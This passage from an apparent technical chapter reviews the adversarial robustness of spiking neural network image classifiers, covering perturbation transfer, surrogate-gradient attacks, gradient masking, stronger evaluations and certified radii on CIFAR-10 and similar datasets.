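The firing rate of the earlier neuron without a leak is close to its input when the input is between 0 and 1. A negative input produces no spikes, just as a ReLU outputs zero. The neuron can spike at most once per step, so engineers rescale the weights or thresholds to keep inputs from exceeding 1. The next layer multiplies the incoming spikes by the copied weights, so its average input is close to the weighted sum in the original network. Each later layer repeats this approximation, with errors from rounding and unevenly timed spikes.

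Suppose each class score in the converted network is within η of the score in the original network. The gap between any two scores then differs by at most 2η between the two networks, so they give the same label to every input on which the original's top score leads by more than 2η. If PGD pushes a wrong class ahead of all the others by more than 2η in the original network, the same image also fools the converted one.

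In the linear classifier with 3,072 weights, a score of 0.5 put the boundary about 4.2 brightness levels away. If conversion changes that score by up to 0.1, the boundary ends up between 3.3 and 5 levels away, which is still within an attacker's budget of 8 levels.

In practice, η may be large. With five time steps, a firing rate can only be 0, 0.2, 0.4, 0.6, 0.8 or 1. Copying the weights alone usually lowers accuracy, so engineers adjust the thresholds and often train the converted network further, which can move the boundary again. Experiments are needed to show whether the converted network's boundary still lies close to the data, as the original network's did.

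### Attacks on nineteen classifiers

Xu, Mahmood and colleagues (2022) ran that experiment in *Attacking the Spike*, as part of a larger study of nineteen classifiers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 (similar photographs in 100 classes) and ImageNet. Their spiking networks all used direct encoding. Some were converted from non-spiking networks, and others were trained from scratch with surrogate gradients.

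They first tested how much the attacker's choice of surrogate gradient matters by running Auto-PGD, a version of PGD that sets its own step size, and varying only the surrogate. The table gives attack success rates on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images that the network had classified correctly, with an L∞ budget of 0.031 (about 8/255). VGG-16 is a standard image network, and SEW ResNet is an architecture designed for spiking networks.

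| Surrogate used by the attacker | VGG-16, converted | VGG-16, trained directly | SEW ResNet, trained directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arctangent | 94.1% | 94.6% | 92.3% |
| Piecewise linear | 93.5% | 89.9% | 93.0% |
| Sigmoid | 41.7% | 78.8% | 64.3% |
| Fast sigmoid | 83.5% | 17.4% | 83.0% |
| Piecewise exponential | 21.8% | 19.6% | 85.9% |

The directly trained VGG-16 appears to resist more than 80% of attacks when the evaluator uses the fast sigmoid as the surrogate, but only about 5% with the arctangent. (The paper's text gives the arctangent's attack success rate as 64.6%, but its table gives 94.6%.) No surrogate is best for every network. Attacks using the piecewise exponential did poorly on the VGG networks but fooled both ImageNet networks on every image at the same perturbation budget.

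Attack success also depended on the surrogate when networks had adversarial training. On CIFAR-100, attacks against HIRE, a training method designed for spiking networks, had success rates from 26.2% to 95.9%. TIC, another such method, gave almost no protection under any surrogate. The most robust network used a method borrowed from conventional networks, but it classified only 66.8% of clean CIFAR-10 images correctly. Attacks on that dataset fooled it on 56% of images with the best surrogate and 34% with the worst.

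A perturbation computed with a poor gradient may fail to transfer to a second network for reasons unrelated to that network.

### Which perturbations transfer

Xu and colleagues tested transfer on CIFAR-10 using the arctangent surrogate and twelve networks: six spiking, three convolutional and three vision transformers. Convolutional networks, such as VGG-16, are conventional image classifiers that apply the same small filters across the whole image. For each pair of networks, they selected 1,000 images that both classified correctly, perturbed them to fool one network and counted how many also fooled the other. They ran four attacks at a budget of 0.031 and reported the highest rate among them. The table shows seven of the networks, with a dash where a network would be tested on perturbations made to fool it. The converted networks in the table ran for ten steps.

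| Perturbations made for | Converted VGG | Converted ResNet | Direct VGG | Direct SEW ResNet | Conventional VGG | Conventional ResNet | Transformer (ViT-L-16) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional VGG | 99% | 83% | 65% | 14% | – | 83% | 11% |
| Conventional ResNet | 74% | 99% | 67% | 15% | 82% | – | 14% |
| Converted VGG | – | 52% | 42% | 14% | 74% | 52% | 6% |
| Direct VGG | 47% | 52% | – | 15% | 44% | 52% | 7% |
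| Direct SEW ResNet | 17% | 18% | 19% | – | 20% | 20% | 5% |
| Transformer | 14% | 17% | 10% | 8% | 10% | 15% | – |

Spiking networks converted from conventional ones kept the originals' vulnerabilities, even when their firing rates were coarse. Perturbations made for the conventional VGG fooled its converted copy on 99% of images, and the figure was the same for the ResNets. With five steps instead of ten, the perturbations still fooled the converted copies on 98% of images.

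In the same test, attacks that used the converted VGG's own surrogate gradient fooled it on only 58% of images. An attacker with full access to the spiking network therefore did worse than one who attacked the conventional original and never looked at a spike. The adversarial examples were there, and the surrogate missed many of them. (The separate test of surrogates reached 94% on a converted VGG-16, so attack settings or differences between the networks may account for part of the gap.)

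Perturbations made for conventional networks fooled the directly trained VGG on 65–67% of images, even though it copied no weights, but fooled the directly trained SEW ResNet on only 14–15%. The shared VGG design can't fully explain the VGG's higher rate, because perturbations made for the conventional ResNet transferred to it slightly better than those made for the conventional VGG. Xu and colleagues summarise their results by saying that directly trained spiking networks and convolutional networks do not have high transferability, which fits the SEW ResNet but not the VGG.

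Perturbations from the directly trained spiking VGG transferred less well in the other direction, fooling the two conventional networks on 44% and 52% of images. If both kinds of network rely on the same features, the most likely reason is the surrogate gradient, which gives the attacker a less accurate direction than a true gradient would. Attacks from conventional to spiking networks are therefore a better test of what the two have in common.

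Perturbations also transferred poorly between vision transformers and conventional convolutional networks, so spikes do not explain the low transfer between transformers and spiking networks. Perturbations made for the transformer in the table fooled the conventional VGG on about 10% of images, and its directly trained spiking counterpart about as often. Those made for a very large convolutional network pretrained on another image collection fooled the conventional VGG on only 6% of images. Differences in design, prior training and image size can evidently all keep transfer low even when no network uses spikes.

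The SEW ResNet is harder to interpret. Its own gradient fooled it easily (92%), so it did not have large margins, but hardly any perturbations made for other networks worked on it. It ran for 4 time steps, while the directly trained VGG ran for 20, and it was the least accurate of the networks listed, at 81%. It seemed to share more vulnerabilities with other networks on ImageNet. With a doubled budget of 0.062, attacks on a single network fooled both the SEW ResNet and a conventional VGG-16 on up to 84% of ImageNet images. At 0.031, an attack designed to transfer fooled both on 62%, compared with about 24% for the same pair of designs on CIFAR-10. The SEW design itself is therefore unlikely to rule out shared vulnerabilities.

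### What transfer reveals about shared features

High transfer to a converted network shows only that conversion preserves the boundary. High transfer to a directly trained network is more informative, because the two networks share data and a task but no weights. Ilyas and colleagues predict this transfer, since networks that learn the same fragile features should be fooled by the same perturbations. The superposition account also predicts it when the networks arrange their features similarly. The 65–67% transfer to the directly trained VGG supports the general idea that spiking and conventional networks learn similar things from the same images, but doesn't favour either explanation.

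Networks can share features even when few adversarial perturbations transfer between them. In the artificial task of Stevinson and colleagues, every network learned to weigh the same pieces of evidence. Transfer between separately trained copies ranged from 5%, when the pieces of evidence varied independently and each network was free to arrange its directions in its own way, to 98%, when strong correlations in the data forced all the networks into nearly the same arrangement. The SEW ResNet could therefore use much the same features as the conventional networks and still be immune to most perturbations made for them.

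A single perturbation can fool two networks even when adversarial examples rarely transfer between them. Xu and colleagues built an attack that combines the gradients of several networks and, at every step, picks the surrogate gradient that raises the loss most for each spiking network. On CIFAR-10, its perturbations fooled both the SEW ResNet and the transformer ViT-L-16 on 96.8% of images. Attacks on one network at a time fooled both on at most 12.5%.

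That result doesn't require shared features. Suppose two linear classifiers have weights of equal magnitude but unrelated signs. The signs agree for about half of the brightness values, and there the same change harms both classifiers. For the rest, a change that harms one classifier helps the other, so the attacker can target each classifier on half of them, and the effects cancel. Each score then moves by about half of the maximum, so a single perturbation can fool both classifiers if both margins are smaller than that shift.

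The relabelling experiment would be a more direct test. Neither Ilyas and colleagues nor Xu and colleagues ran it on spiking networks, so their results don't test the fragile-feature explanation there. The relabelled CIFAR-10 pictures are publicly available and were made with a conventional network, so the experiment would need no surrogate gradient to make the perturbations. A researcher could train a spiking network on these pictures and test it on ordinary photographs. If a network trained on the version with fixed target classes scored well above 10%, that would mean it can learn the same faint patterns.

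The experiment could also help explain the SEW ResNet's low transfer rate. Ilyas and colleagues trained five conventional network designs on their relabelled pictures and found that transferred perturbations most often fooled the designs that learned most from those pictures. If the same holds for spiking networks, the directly trained VGG should learn much more from the relabelled pictures than the SEW ResNet. If the SEW ResNet learned just as much, its low transfer rate would have to come from how it arranges the features, not from which ones it uses.

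## Finding a harmful direction when the true gradient is zero

FGSM and PGD follow the gradient of the loss, but in a spiking network with direct encoding that gradient is zero at almost every image. An attack that used it would return the image unchanged. Attackers therefore use an approximate gradient, and the quality of the approximation strongly affects how robust the network appears to be.

### Existence and findability

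An image has an adversarial example if the network gives a different label to some image within the perturbation budget. A zero gradient doesn't change these labels, so it affects only the search for such an image, as the linear classifier with a step-function score showed. *Defense Through Diverse Directions* (2020) also distinguishes between whether adversarial examples exist and whether an attack can find them when it discusses defences that spoil the attacker's gradient.

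In the classifier with two output neurons, A for "cat" and B for "dog", changing every brightness value by one level, in the right pattern, turned the label from "cat" to "dog". But an attacker who tested the 3,072 values one at a time would find nothing, because none of the tests would change any spikes. Even turning a single value from black to white moves each neuron's summed input by only 0.01, and B needs 0.033 more before it fires.

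If a network has no randomness, anyone can check a claimed adversarial example by measuring the perturbation and running the network on the altered image. An attack can therefore miss vulnerable images but can't overstate their number, so its success rate is a lower bound on the share of images that are vulnerable by this definition. If one attack fools the network on an image and another fails within the same budget, we can't infer anything about the margin from the failure.

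### What a surrogate gradient measures

An attacker can use the same surrogate gradients as training does. For a first-layer neuron at one time step, the surrogate slope of its spike with respect to brightness value i is

g(V − θ) × (rise in V per unit of summed input) × wᵢ.

Only the first factor is made up, while the other two come from the real network and measure how strongly and in which direction each brightness value pushes the potential. The curve g is highest at the threshold and falls on both sides, so it gives the most weight to neurons that a small change in potential could flip.

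A common choice is the arctangent surrogate,

g(u) = α / (2·[1 + (παu/2)²]),

where u = V − θ is the potential's distance from the threshold and α sets the width of the curve. The table applies it with α = 2 to neuron A, whose input is 0.60. For simplicity, the calculation treats the reset as fixed.

| Step | Potential V | Distance u | Slope g(u) | Rise in V per unit of input | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
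| 1 | 0.60 | −0.40 | 0.39 | 1 | 0.39 |
| 2 | 0.90 | −0.10 | 0.91 | 1.5 | 1.37 |
| 3 | 1.05 | 0.05 | 0.98 | 1.75 | 1.71 |
| 4 | 0.625 | −0.375 | 0.42 | 1.875 | 0.79 |

The true slope is zero at all four steps. The surrogate slopes add up to about 4.2, mostly from steps 2 and 3, when the potential was closest to the threshold. The surrogate gradient of A's spike count is therefore about 4.2 times A's weights. The same calculation for B gives 4.5 times B's weights, which are opposite in sign to A's. To make B's count overtake A's, an attacker should lower every value that has a positive weight in A and raise every value that has a negative one. FGSM finds this pattern, the same one that turned "cat" into "dog", in one step.

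With the reset fixed, any curve that is positive everywhere gives the same signs, because it only multiplies the weights by a positive number.

In a deeper network, many neurons respond to the same pixel, and their effects on the loss can conflict. The curve then determines how much weight each neuron gets. Giving the most weight to neurons near the threshold is reasonable, since *Robust Spiking Neural Networks Against Adversarial Attacks* derives that these neurons set the upper limit on how strong an attack can be. But no fixed distance from the threshold counts as "near", so the attacker has to choose the curve's width.

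### Narrow and wide curves

A larger α makes the arctangent curve taller and narrower while the area under it stays at 1.

| α | Slope at the threshold | 0.1 away | 0.5 away | 1 away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.91 | 0.29 | 0.09 |
| 20 | 10 | 0.92 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
| 200 | 100 | 0.10 | 0.004 | 0.001 |

The narrow curve is more accurate in one sense. Adding up the area under g from left to right gives an S-shaped curve that approximates the spike function. For a neuron 0.5 below the threshold, the true value of the spike function is zero. The S-shaped curve gives 0.18 with α = 2, as if the neuron had emitted about a fifth of a spike, and 0.002 with α = 200.

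But the narrow curve provides almost no signal away from the threshold, and the signal shrinks further with each layer. Along a path through five neurons, each 0.5 from its threshold, the surrogate slopes multiply to about 0.002 with α = 2 and about 10⁻¹² with α = 200. This shrinking is uneven, so a few neurons that happen to be very close to the threshold largely determine the direction of the attack. Equal shrinking would do no harm, because PGD keeps only the signs of the final slopes.

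The width that gives the better direction can depend on the budget. Suppose that brightening a pixel raises the potentials of two hidden neurons, P and Q, by the same amount. P is silent, 0.5 below the threshold, and a spike from P would raise the wrong class's score by 5. Q is firing, 0.1 above the threshold, and silencing it would lower the correct class's score by 1. The attacker can brighten the pixel to push P towards firing or darken it to push Q towards silence.

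With α = 2, the score for brightening the pixel is 0.29 × 5, or about 1.4, and the score for darkening it is 0.91, so the attack brightens it. With α = 20, the scores are 0.2 and 0.92, so the attack darkens it. Darkening is correct if the whole perturbation can move these potentials by only 0.2, because P cannot reach its threshold. Brightening is correct if the perturbation can move them by 0.6, because either neuron can flip and flipping P does five times as much damage.

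This also helps explain why *Attacking the Spike* found no surrogate curve that was best for every network. Potentials may lie close to the threshold in one network or layer and far from it in another.

### Differentiating firing rates

*Rate Gradient Approximation Attack Threats Deep Spiking Neural Networks* (Bu, Ding and colleagues, 2023) computes gradients from each neuron's firing rate rather than from its individual spikes. The firing rate is the number of spikes divided by the number of time steps.

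As in conversion, a neuron without a leak fires at a rate of about I/θ for a constant input I. This relationship has a useful slope, 1/θ, unlike the spike function. Bu and colleagues multiplied such slopes by the weights, layer by layer, from the loss back to the image. They stretched the line so that it reached the maximum rate at 2θ instead of θ, because a cutoff at θ would have wrongly given many neurons a slope of zero. For leaky neurons, whose rate jumps once the input is strong enough to make them fire, they used a gentle slope below that point and a steeper one above it.

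The method discards the timing of spikes, so an initial experiment tested whether timing mattered by randomly reordering each neuron's output spikes in trained networks while keeping their number the same. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell by less than one percentage point in four directly trained networks and rose very slightly in a converted one. The later layers evidently relied almost entirely on spike counts.

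They then attacked ordinarily trained networks at 8/255, comparing rate gradients with a triangular surrogate applied at every time step. The table gives attack success rates on CIFAR-10. The decimals in these rates are consistent with counting only the images that each network classified correctly before the attack.

| Network and attack | Step-by-step surrogate | Rate gradient |
|---|---|---|
| VGG-11, 8 steps, no leak, FGSM | 86.3% | 93.7% |
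| VGG-11, 8 steps, no leak, PGD (5 iterations) | 99.5% | 99.8% |
| ResNet-17, 8 steps, leaky, FGSM | 84.2% | 92.9% |
| ResNet-17, 8 steps, leaky, PGD (5 iterations) | 99.9% | 100% |

The rate gradient has a clear advantage with FGSM, while with PGD both methods fool the networks nearly every time. It also takes less computation, since the attacker doesn't have to work back through every time step. In the paper's timing test, it took 6.3 seconds instead of 10.7.

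An attacker can estimate the rates more precisely by running the network for more time steps while computing the perturbation. With rate gradients, doubling the number of steps raised the FGSM success rate on the VGG-11 from 93.7% to 94.7%. The perturbed images were still tested on the network at its normal eight steps. Doubling the steps did not help the step-by-step surrogate (86.3% before and 86.1% after).

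These results suggest that a rate-coded network behaves much like a conventional one. For neurons without a leak, the rate gradient is approximately the gradient of a conventional network with the same weights and ReLUs capped at one. A direction computed this way fools the spiking network on 94% of images in a single step, so the spiking network's decision boundary must depend on much the same combinations of pixels as the conventional network's. Bu and colleagues also compared six spiking VGG-11 networks with a conventional one whose activations took only a limited set of values. FGSM with rate gradients fooled each of the six more often than ordinary FGSM fooled the conventional network.

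The argument holds only where spike counts carry the information. Xu, Gu and colleagues (2026) point out in *On the Role of Temporal Granularity in the Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks* that most studies of robustness over time have used time-averaged gradients. These gradients could miss weaknesses that depend on when spikes arrive.

### Gradient masking

Many published defences also rely on gradient masking, which made Galloway and colleagues' binarised network look robust. In *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018) examined nine defences accepted that year by ICLR, a machine-learning conference, and found that seven relied on masking. Their new attacks defeated six of the seven completely and one partially, while staying within the limits that each defence's designers had set for the attacker.

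"Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security" identifies three reasons why a defence's gradient may not be useful for an attack. The gradient may be missing or wrong because the defence contains a step with no useful derivative. Randomness in the classifier can make a gradient computed from one run misleading. In a very long chain of computations, the gradient can shrink to almost nothing or become extremely large. Spiking networks were not among the nine defences the paper examined, but they can have all three problems, because a spike has no useful derivative, Poisson encoding is random, and the gradient has to pass through many layers and time steps.

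Thermometer encoding is the closest of the seven to spiking, because it replaces continuous brightness values with zeros and ones. With ten levels, each value becomes ten digits, and digit k is 1 if the brightness exceeds k/10, so 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the brightness to 0.69 leaves these digits unchanged, even though the increase of 0.03 is nearly the full 8/255 usually allowed. The designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues blamed for adversarial examples.

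The encoding removes small changes to some brightness values. But if brightness is spread evenly between 0 and 1, more than half of the values lie within 0.031 of a level and can cross it. A value that crosses a level changes a whole digit, just as a neuron that crosses its threshold changes a whole spike.

Athalye and colleagues attacked this encoding by keeping the real digits in the forward pass and replacing each jump with a ramp in the backward pass. This is in principle the same method as a surrogate gradient. They found that the attack was many times less effective when both passes used the smooth version, so it matters that the forward pass uses the real, discrete network. They also warned that attacks using approximate slopes often need more iterations, because each step is inexact.

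The table shows accuracy on CIFAR-10 with a budget of 0.031.

| Network | Attack by the defence's designers | Attack by Athalye and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | 50% | 0% |
| Thermometer encoding with adversarial training | 80% | 30% |

Even at half the budget, the network without adversarial training kept only 1% accuracy. It was no more robust than an ordinary network, and had appeared to keep 50% accuracy only because the original attack was weak.

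The 30% is more surprising, because a network with adversarial training but no thermometer encoding kept 47% accuracy against Athalye and colleagues' attack. The encoding appears to have made adversarial training less effective. They attribute this to training on perturbations from the weaker attack used by the encoding's designers. A network trained only against weak attacks remains vulnerable to stronger ones, and the same problem can arise when a spiking network is trained on perturbations computed with a poor surrogate.

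### Stronger attacks on adversarially trained spiking networks

Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness for Spiking Neural Networks*, tested how much of the robustness reported for spiking networks survives a better attack. They left out networks without robust training, against which they say Auto-PGD with many iterations and a basic surrogate often reaches a 100% success rate. It is less certain whether networks that appear to resist attack are actually robust.

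Their main CIFAR-10 network was a 19-layer SEW ResNet with direct encoding, leaky neurons and four time steps. Its adversarial training used five-step PGD at 8/255, a common setting for spiking networks. The trained network classified 78.7% of clean images correctly.

Their attack changes both the surrogate and the way it takes steps. The surrogate is the arctangent curve, but each neuron at each time step gets its own width, which the attack updates as it runs. To set the width, Wang and colleagues measure how much of the area under the curve lies closer to the threshold than the neuron's potential does. This share is near 0 when the slope is still close to its peak and near 1 when the slope has almost vanished. They then make each curve as narrow as possible while keeping the average share at or below a limit A:

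α = (2/(πd))·tan(πA/2),

where d is the potential's average distance from the threshold. With A = 0.87, this gives α ≈ 3.07/d. A neuron that usually stays 0.5 from its threshold gets α ≈ 6, and one that stays within 0.05 gets about 61. (The attack estimates d from a running average and adds an allowance for variation, which makes the curves a little wider.)

Wang and colleagues' new optimiser reduces the effect of the remaining errors. If the sign of a brightness value's slope keeps changing, the slope is probably mostly error, but PGD still moves that value by a full step. The new optimiser accumulates the gradients from successive steps, so slopes with alternating signs tend to cancel. It then scales the move for each value separately, up to the current step size.

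The table gives attack success rates after 100 iterations at 8/255.

| Surrogate | Auto-PGD | New optimiser |
|---|---|---|
| The one used in training | 75.4% | 75.1% |
| Adaptive width | 84.1% | 88.4% |

The better optimiser did not improve attacks that used the training surrogate, apparently because the surrogate's directions were too inaccurate for careful steps to help. The two improvements together raised the attack success rate by 13 percentage points, with most of the gain coming from the adaptive width. These rates seem to count all test images, including those that the network misclassified before any attack. On a smaller dataset, the rates are whole tenths of a percent, which fits a count over all the test inputs but not over the correctly classified ones. If they do count all images, the network's robust accuracy fell from about 25% to 12%.

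Success rates also rose under three other forms of robust training on CIFAR-10, from between 61% and 71% to between 77% and 86%. The most extreme result came from a network built with neurons that do not reset. Attacks using the training surrogate fooled this network on about 78% of images and another published attack on only about 44%, while the full new attack reached 98.6%. Testing with the published attack alone would therefore have greatly overstated the network's robustness. With Poisson encoding, however, the other published attack did slightly better than the new one, at 63.6% against 62.8%.

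The success rate can exceed 88.4%. It was still rising slowly after 1,000 iterations for every optimiser tested, and allowing more variation raised the 100-iteration rate to 89.3%.

Two earlier methods did worse than the basic surrogate, which contradicts the papers that introduced them. With Auto-PGD, Bu and colleagues' rate gradient fooled the main network on 63.9% of images. A method that sets the surrogate's width from the spread of potentials across a batch of images reached 69.3%, and the training surrogate reached 75.4%. Wang and colleagues explain that the original comparisons used PGD with only 10 iterations, so the higher success rates may just reflect a faster start. (The published settings of Bu and colleagues were shorter still, with one or five.)

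The explanation is plausible, but the networks also differed. Bu and colleagues attacked networks that had not been adversarially trained, and five steps of PGD fooled them almost every time with either gradient. The rate gradient can be a good guide to a nearby decision boundary but become a poor one when adversarial training moves the boundary further away. Timing may be part of the reason, since a method that combines firing rates with spike timing reached 77.2% on the main network, ahead of both the rate gradient and the training surrogate. The similarity to conventional networks that Bu and colleagues found may therefore be weaker after adversarial training.

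Wang and colleagues conclude that researchers have significantly overestimated the robustness of current spiking networks. They also argue that adversarial training suffers from the same weak attacks, usually five to ten PGD steps with the training surrogate. The full attack still failed on about one image in nine, so their results don't show that the training is useless, although the attack may have missed adversarial examples for some of those images.

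### Reading a claim of robustness

Athalye and colleagues list five signs that an attack is getting poor gradients:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an attack with many steps.
- Attacks that do not use the network's gradient succeed more often than attacks that do.
- An attack without any limit on the perturbation still fails on some images.
- Random sampling finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
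- A larger budget does not lead to more successes.

At least two of these signs appear in published results on spiking networks. When Bu and colleagues attacked a VGG-11 with Poisson encoding, FGSM with the step-by-step surrogate fooled it on 55.0% of images, but five-step PGD fooled it on only 51.9%. More steps should not make an attack weaker, so much of the network's apparent advantage over those with direct encoding may come from bad gradients. To handle randomness like that of Poisson encoding, Athalye and colleagues average the gradient over many runs before each step. The other sign appears in *Attacking the Spike*, where perturbations computed on a conventional VGG fooled its converted spiking version far more often than perturbations computed with the spiking version's own surrogate gradient.

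The absence of these signs doesn't prove that a network is robust. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) argues that researchers now treat the list as a sufficient test, although it doesn't cover every case of masking. Athalye and colleagues had themselves cautioned that it might miss some cases.

A credible evaluation of a spiking network should try hard to break it, using several surrogate gradients of different widths, perturbations made for other networks, and enough iterations for the success rate to stop rising. It should also count an image as vulnerable if any of the attacks succeeds on it. If two attacks each fool a network on 60 of 100 images, and 30 of those images are the same for both, the network is vulnerable on at least 90, but reporting either attack alone would give 60.

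Defences that change the gradient need particular care. *Quantifying How Training Gradient Sparsity Affect Spiking Neural Network Accuracy And Robustness* (2025) argues that sparser gradients limit what attacks can achieve, but a lower success rate for gradient attacks could come from either a larger margin or a less successful search. Athalye and colleagues also point out that making a classifier take ten times as long to attack does not make it more robust. In Wang and colleagues' tests on a batch of 256 images, 100 steps took 15.4 seconds with the adaptive surrogate and 11.3 seconds with the basic one.

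Comparing a spiking and a conventional network using the same PGD attack, budget and number of steps favours the spiking network, even though the settings look equal. PGD follows the exact gradient in the conventional network but only an approximation in the spiking one.

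## Whether spiking networks are harder to fool than conventional ones

A fair comparison needs two networks with similar accuracy on clean images, the same perturbation budget and equally strong attacks on both. Clean accuracy matters because making a network more robust often lowers it. For example, no perturbation can change the output of a classifier that labels every image a cat, so its accuracy on CIFAR-10 stays at 10% at any budget, which is higher than that of many ordinary networks under PGD.

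A sufficiently strong attack is the hardest condition to meet. Suppose a conventional and a spiking network both have a true robust accuracy of 5%. An attack succeeds on 99% of the vulnerable images in the conventional network, where the gradient is exact, but on only 90% in the spiking one. The measured robust accuracies are then about 6% and 14.5%, so the spiking network appears more robust by over eight percentage points, even though the two are equally easy to fool. Because a weak attack can only make a network look more robust than it is, a test in which the spiking network does worse is more informative than one in which it does better.

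### Early claims of inherent robustness

*A Comprehensive Analysis on Adversarial Robustness of Spiking Neural Networks* (Sharmin, Panda and colleagues, 2019) compared three versions of a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10. The conventional version classified 89.5% of clean images correctly, a converted spiking version 85.6% and a directly trained spiking version 87.1%. The researchers attacked a spiking network by copying its weights into a conventional one and following that network's gradient.

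When the attacker had full access to each network, FGSM at 8/255 lowered accuracy by 27.8 percentage points for the conventional network, 43.5 for the converted spiking network and 35.5 for the directly trained one. The spiking networks lost more accuracy even though the attack on them was only approximate, which is evidence against their being inherently harder to fool. The images were rescaled to average zero, so the perturbation size may not match 8/255 in other studies. The spiking networks did better than the conventional one against a multi-step targeted attack and against perturbations made for a separate network.

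*Is Spiking Secure?*, also from 2019, is often cited as evidence of robustness, but it reports its attack on only one test image. It compared a spiking and a conventional network of the same size on MNIST, with clean accuracies of 96.2% and 97.1%. The attacker tried to make the networks read a handwritten 5 as a 3, changing only pixels inside a small window and using the networks' outputs, not their gradients.

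With a 5 × 5 pixel window, the attack fooled the conventional network but not the spiking one. With a 7 × 7 window, it fooled both, but the spiking network was fooled at about half the distance (10.9 against 21.2 on the study's scale). One step later, the spiking network classified the digit as a 5 again. Its neurons fire at random, so chance may have caused either change. The result with the larger window favours the conventional network, but one digit is not enough to show which network is more robust.

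The case for inherent robustness relies more on *Inherent Adversarial Robustness of Deep Spiking Neural Networks*, by Sharmin, Rathi and colleagues (2020). This time, they attacked the spiking networks with surrogate gradients, again at 8/255. The table compares the accuracy of conventional networks with that of spiking networks that the researchers converted and then trained further, when the attacker has full access.

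| Dataset and network | Clean, conventional | Clean, spiking | FGSM, conventional | FGSM, spiking | PGD (7 steps), conventional | PGD (7 steps), spiking |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, VGG5 | 90.0% | 89.3% | 10.4% | 15.0% | 1.8% | 3.8% |
| CIFAR-10, ResNet20 | 88.0% | 86.1% | 28.9% | 31.3% | 1.9% | 4.9% |
| CIFAR-100, VGG11 | 67.1% | 64.4% | 17.1% | 15.5% | 8.5% | 6.3% |

Clean accuracy is similar and the budget is the same, so these comparisons meet two of the three conditions. The spiking networks lead by 2 to 5 points on CIFAR-10 and trail by about 2 on CIFAR-100. A slightly weaker attack could produce leads of that size, and another experiment in the paper suggests that the attack was weaker. FGSM perturbations made for one spiking VGG5 left a second, separately trained spiking VGG5 with 32.9% accuracy, while those made for a conventional VGG5 left it with 21.5%. The surrogate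 gradient of a spiking network therefore produced a weaker attack on another spiking network than the exact gradient of a conventional network did.

Sharmin and colleagues put more weight on tests in which all the networks received the same perturbed images, made for a separate conventional network. The further-trained spiking networks did better than the conventional ones in every such test, by between 0.1 and 6.7 points. But the same images may be a weaker attack on spiking networks, because perturbations made for one conventional network may suit other conventional networks better. The figures also vary between tables. For PGD on VGG5, the conventional network scores 9.3% and the further-trained spiking one 16.0% in one table, but they score 4.7% and 9.7% in another, where the converted network scores highest, at 11.6%.

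### Leak, threshold and time window

In their 2020 study, Sharmin and colleagues offer two explanations of why spiking neurons might resist perturbations. One is that the neurons shrink a perturbation as it passes through. The study fed a clean image and its perturbed copy to ReLU units and to leaky spiking neurons, and averaged the spikes over time. The L2 distance between the two images stayed at 0.6 after the ReLUs but fell to 0.3 after the spiking neurons. However, the spiking neurons also dimmed the image itself. If the signal is also halved, the next layer can undo the change by doubling its weights, leaving the margin unchanged.

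The other explanation is leak. When the researchers trained the spiking VGG5 with more leak, lowering β to 0.95, its accuracy on images made to fool a conventional network rose by 3 to 6 points. They argue that leak helps by making neurons fire less often. For a constant input I, a neuron that starts from zero after each spike fires about once every

n = log(1 − (θ/I)(1 − β)) / log β

steps. With θ = 1 and an input of 0.1, that is every 10 steps without a leak and every 13.5 steps with β = 0.95.

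A leaky neuron can fire less and still be more sensitive to its input. If the input rises from 0.10 to 0.11, the firing rate of the neuron without a leak rises from 0.100 to 0.110, while the leaky neuron's rises from 0.074 to 0.085. The leaky neuron's change is slightly larger in absolute terms, and in relative terms it is 14% instead of 10%. But the leak also removes some disturbances completely, because the leaky neuron never fires at inputs below 0.05. Which effect dominates in a trained network depends on how strong its neurons' inputs are. Since the test used only transferred perturbations, the 3 to 6 points may also mean that a leakier network has less in common with the conventional one.

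*Securing Deep Spiking Neural Networks against Adversarial Attacks through Inherent Structural Parameters* (2020) varied the firing threshold and the number of time steps, and tested the networks against attacks that had full access to them. It reports that the best settings gave "85% higher robustness" than a conventional network, which could mean a rise from 10% to 18.5% or a gain of 85 percentage points. Choosing the most robust spiking network from many settings before comparing it with a conventional one also favors the spiking network.

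Changing the threshold may also weaken an attack without making the network any harder to fool. If a designer doubles a first-layer neuron's threshold, weights and bias, its potential doubles too, so it fires at exactly the same steps for every image and the margins are unchanged. But every potential now lies twice as far from the threshold, where a surrogate curve of fixed width has a much smaller slope. An attack that uses this slope may therefore do worse, even though the network labels every possible image exactly as before. Anyone who claims that a structural setting improves robustness has to rule this out, for example by repeating the attack with wider and narrower surrogates.

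### Random inputs and certified radii

Poisson encoding can protect a classifier even if the spikes inside the network don't help. If the user runs the network many times on an image and takes the most frequent label, the result averages the network's output over the random input spikes and cannot change abruptly when the image changes slightly.

To see why, compare a clean image with its perturbed copy. At each step, the computer draws a random number between 0 and 1 for every brightness value and emits a spike if the brightness exceeds it. Give both images the same random numbers. A spike then differs only when its random number falls between the old and new brightness, which happens with probability |δᵢ|. Over T steps, the chance that any spike differs is at most T times the sum of all the changes. If the clean image gets the right label in a share p of runs, the right label keeps its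 majority as long as

T·(|δ₁| + |δ₂| + … + |δₘ|) < p − ½.

A certificate is a proof that no perturbation within a certain size can change the label, whichever attack produced it. *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Rate Encoded Spiking Neural Networks* (Mukhoty et al., 2024) extends certification to rate-encoded spiking networks.

The simple certificate above is very weak. With p = 99% and four time steps, it covers changes that add up to 31 brightness levels over the whole image, while a budget of 8/255 allows 24,576. A sharper calculation takes account of how hard it is to notice a few changed spikes among so many random ones. For mid-grey pixels and a perturbation spread over many of them, it gives approximately

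certified L2 radius = σ·z, with σ = 0.5/√T.

Here σ is the standard deviation of a pixel's spikes averaged over the T steps, and z is the number of standard deviations that corresponds to p on a normal distribution (2.33 for 99%).

| Time steps | Noise σ | Certified L2 radius at p = 99% | Same radius in brightness levels per value (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 1.16 | 5.4 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.58 | 2.7 |
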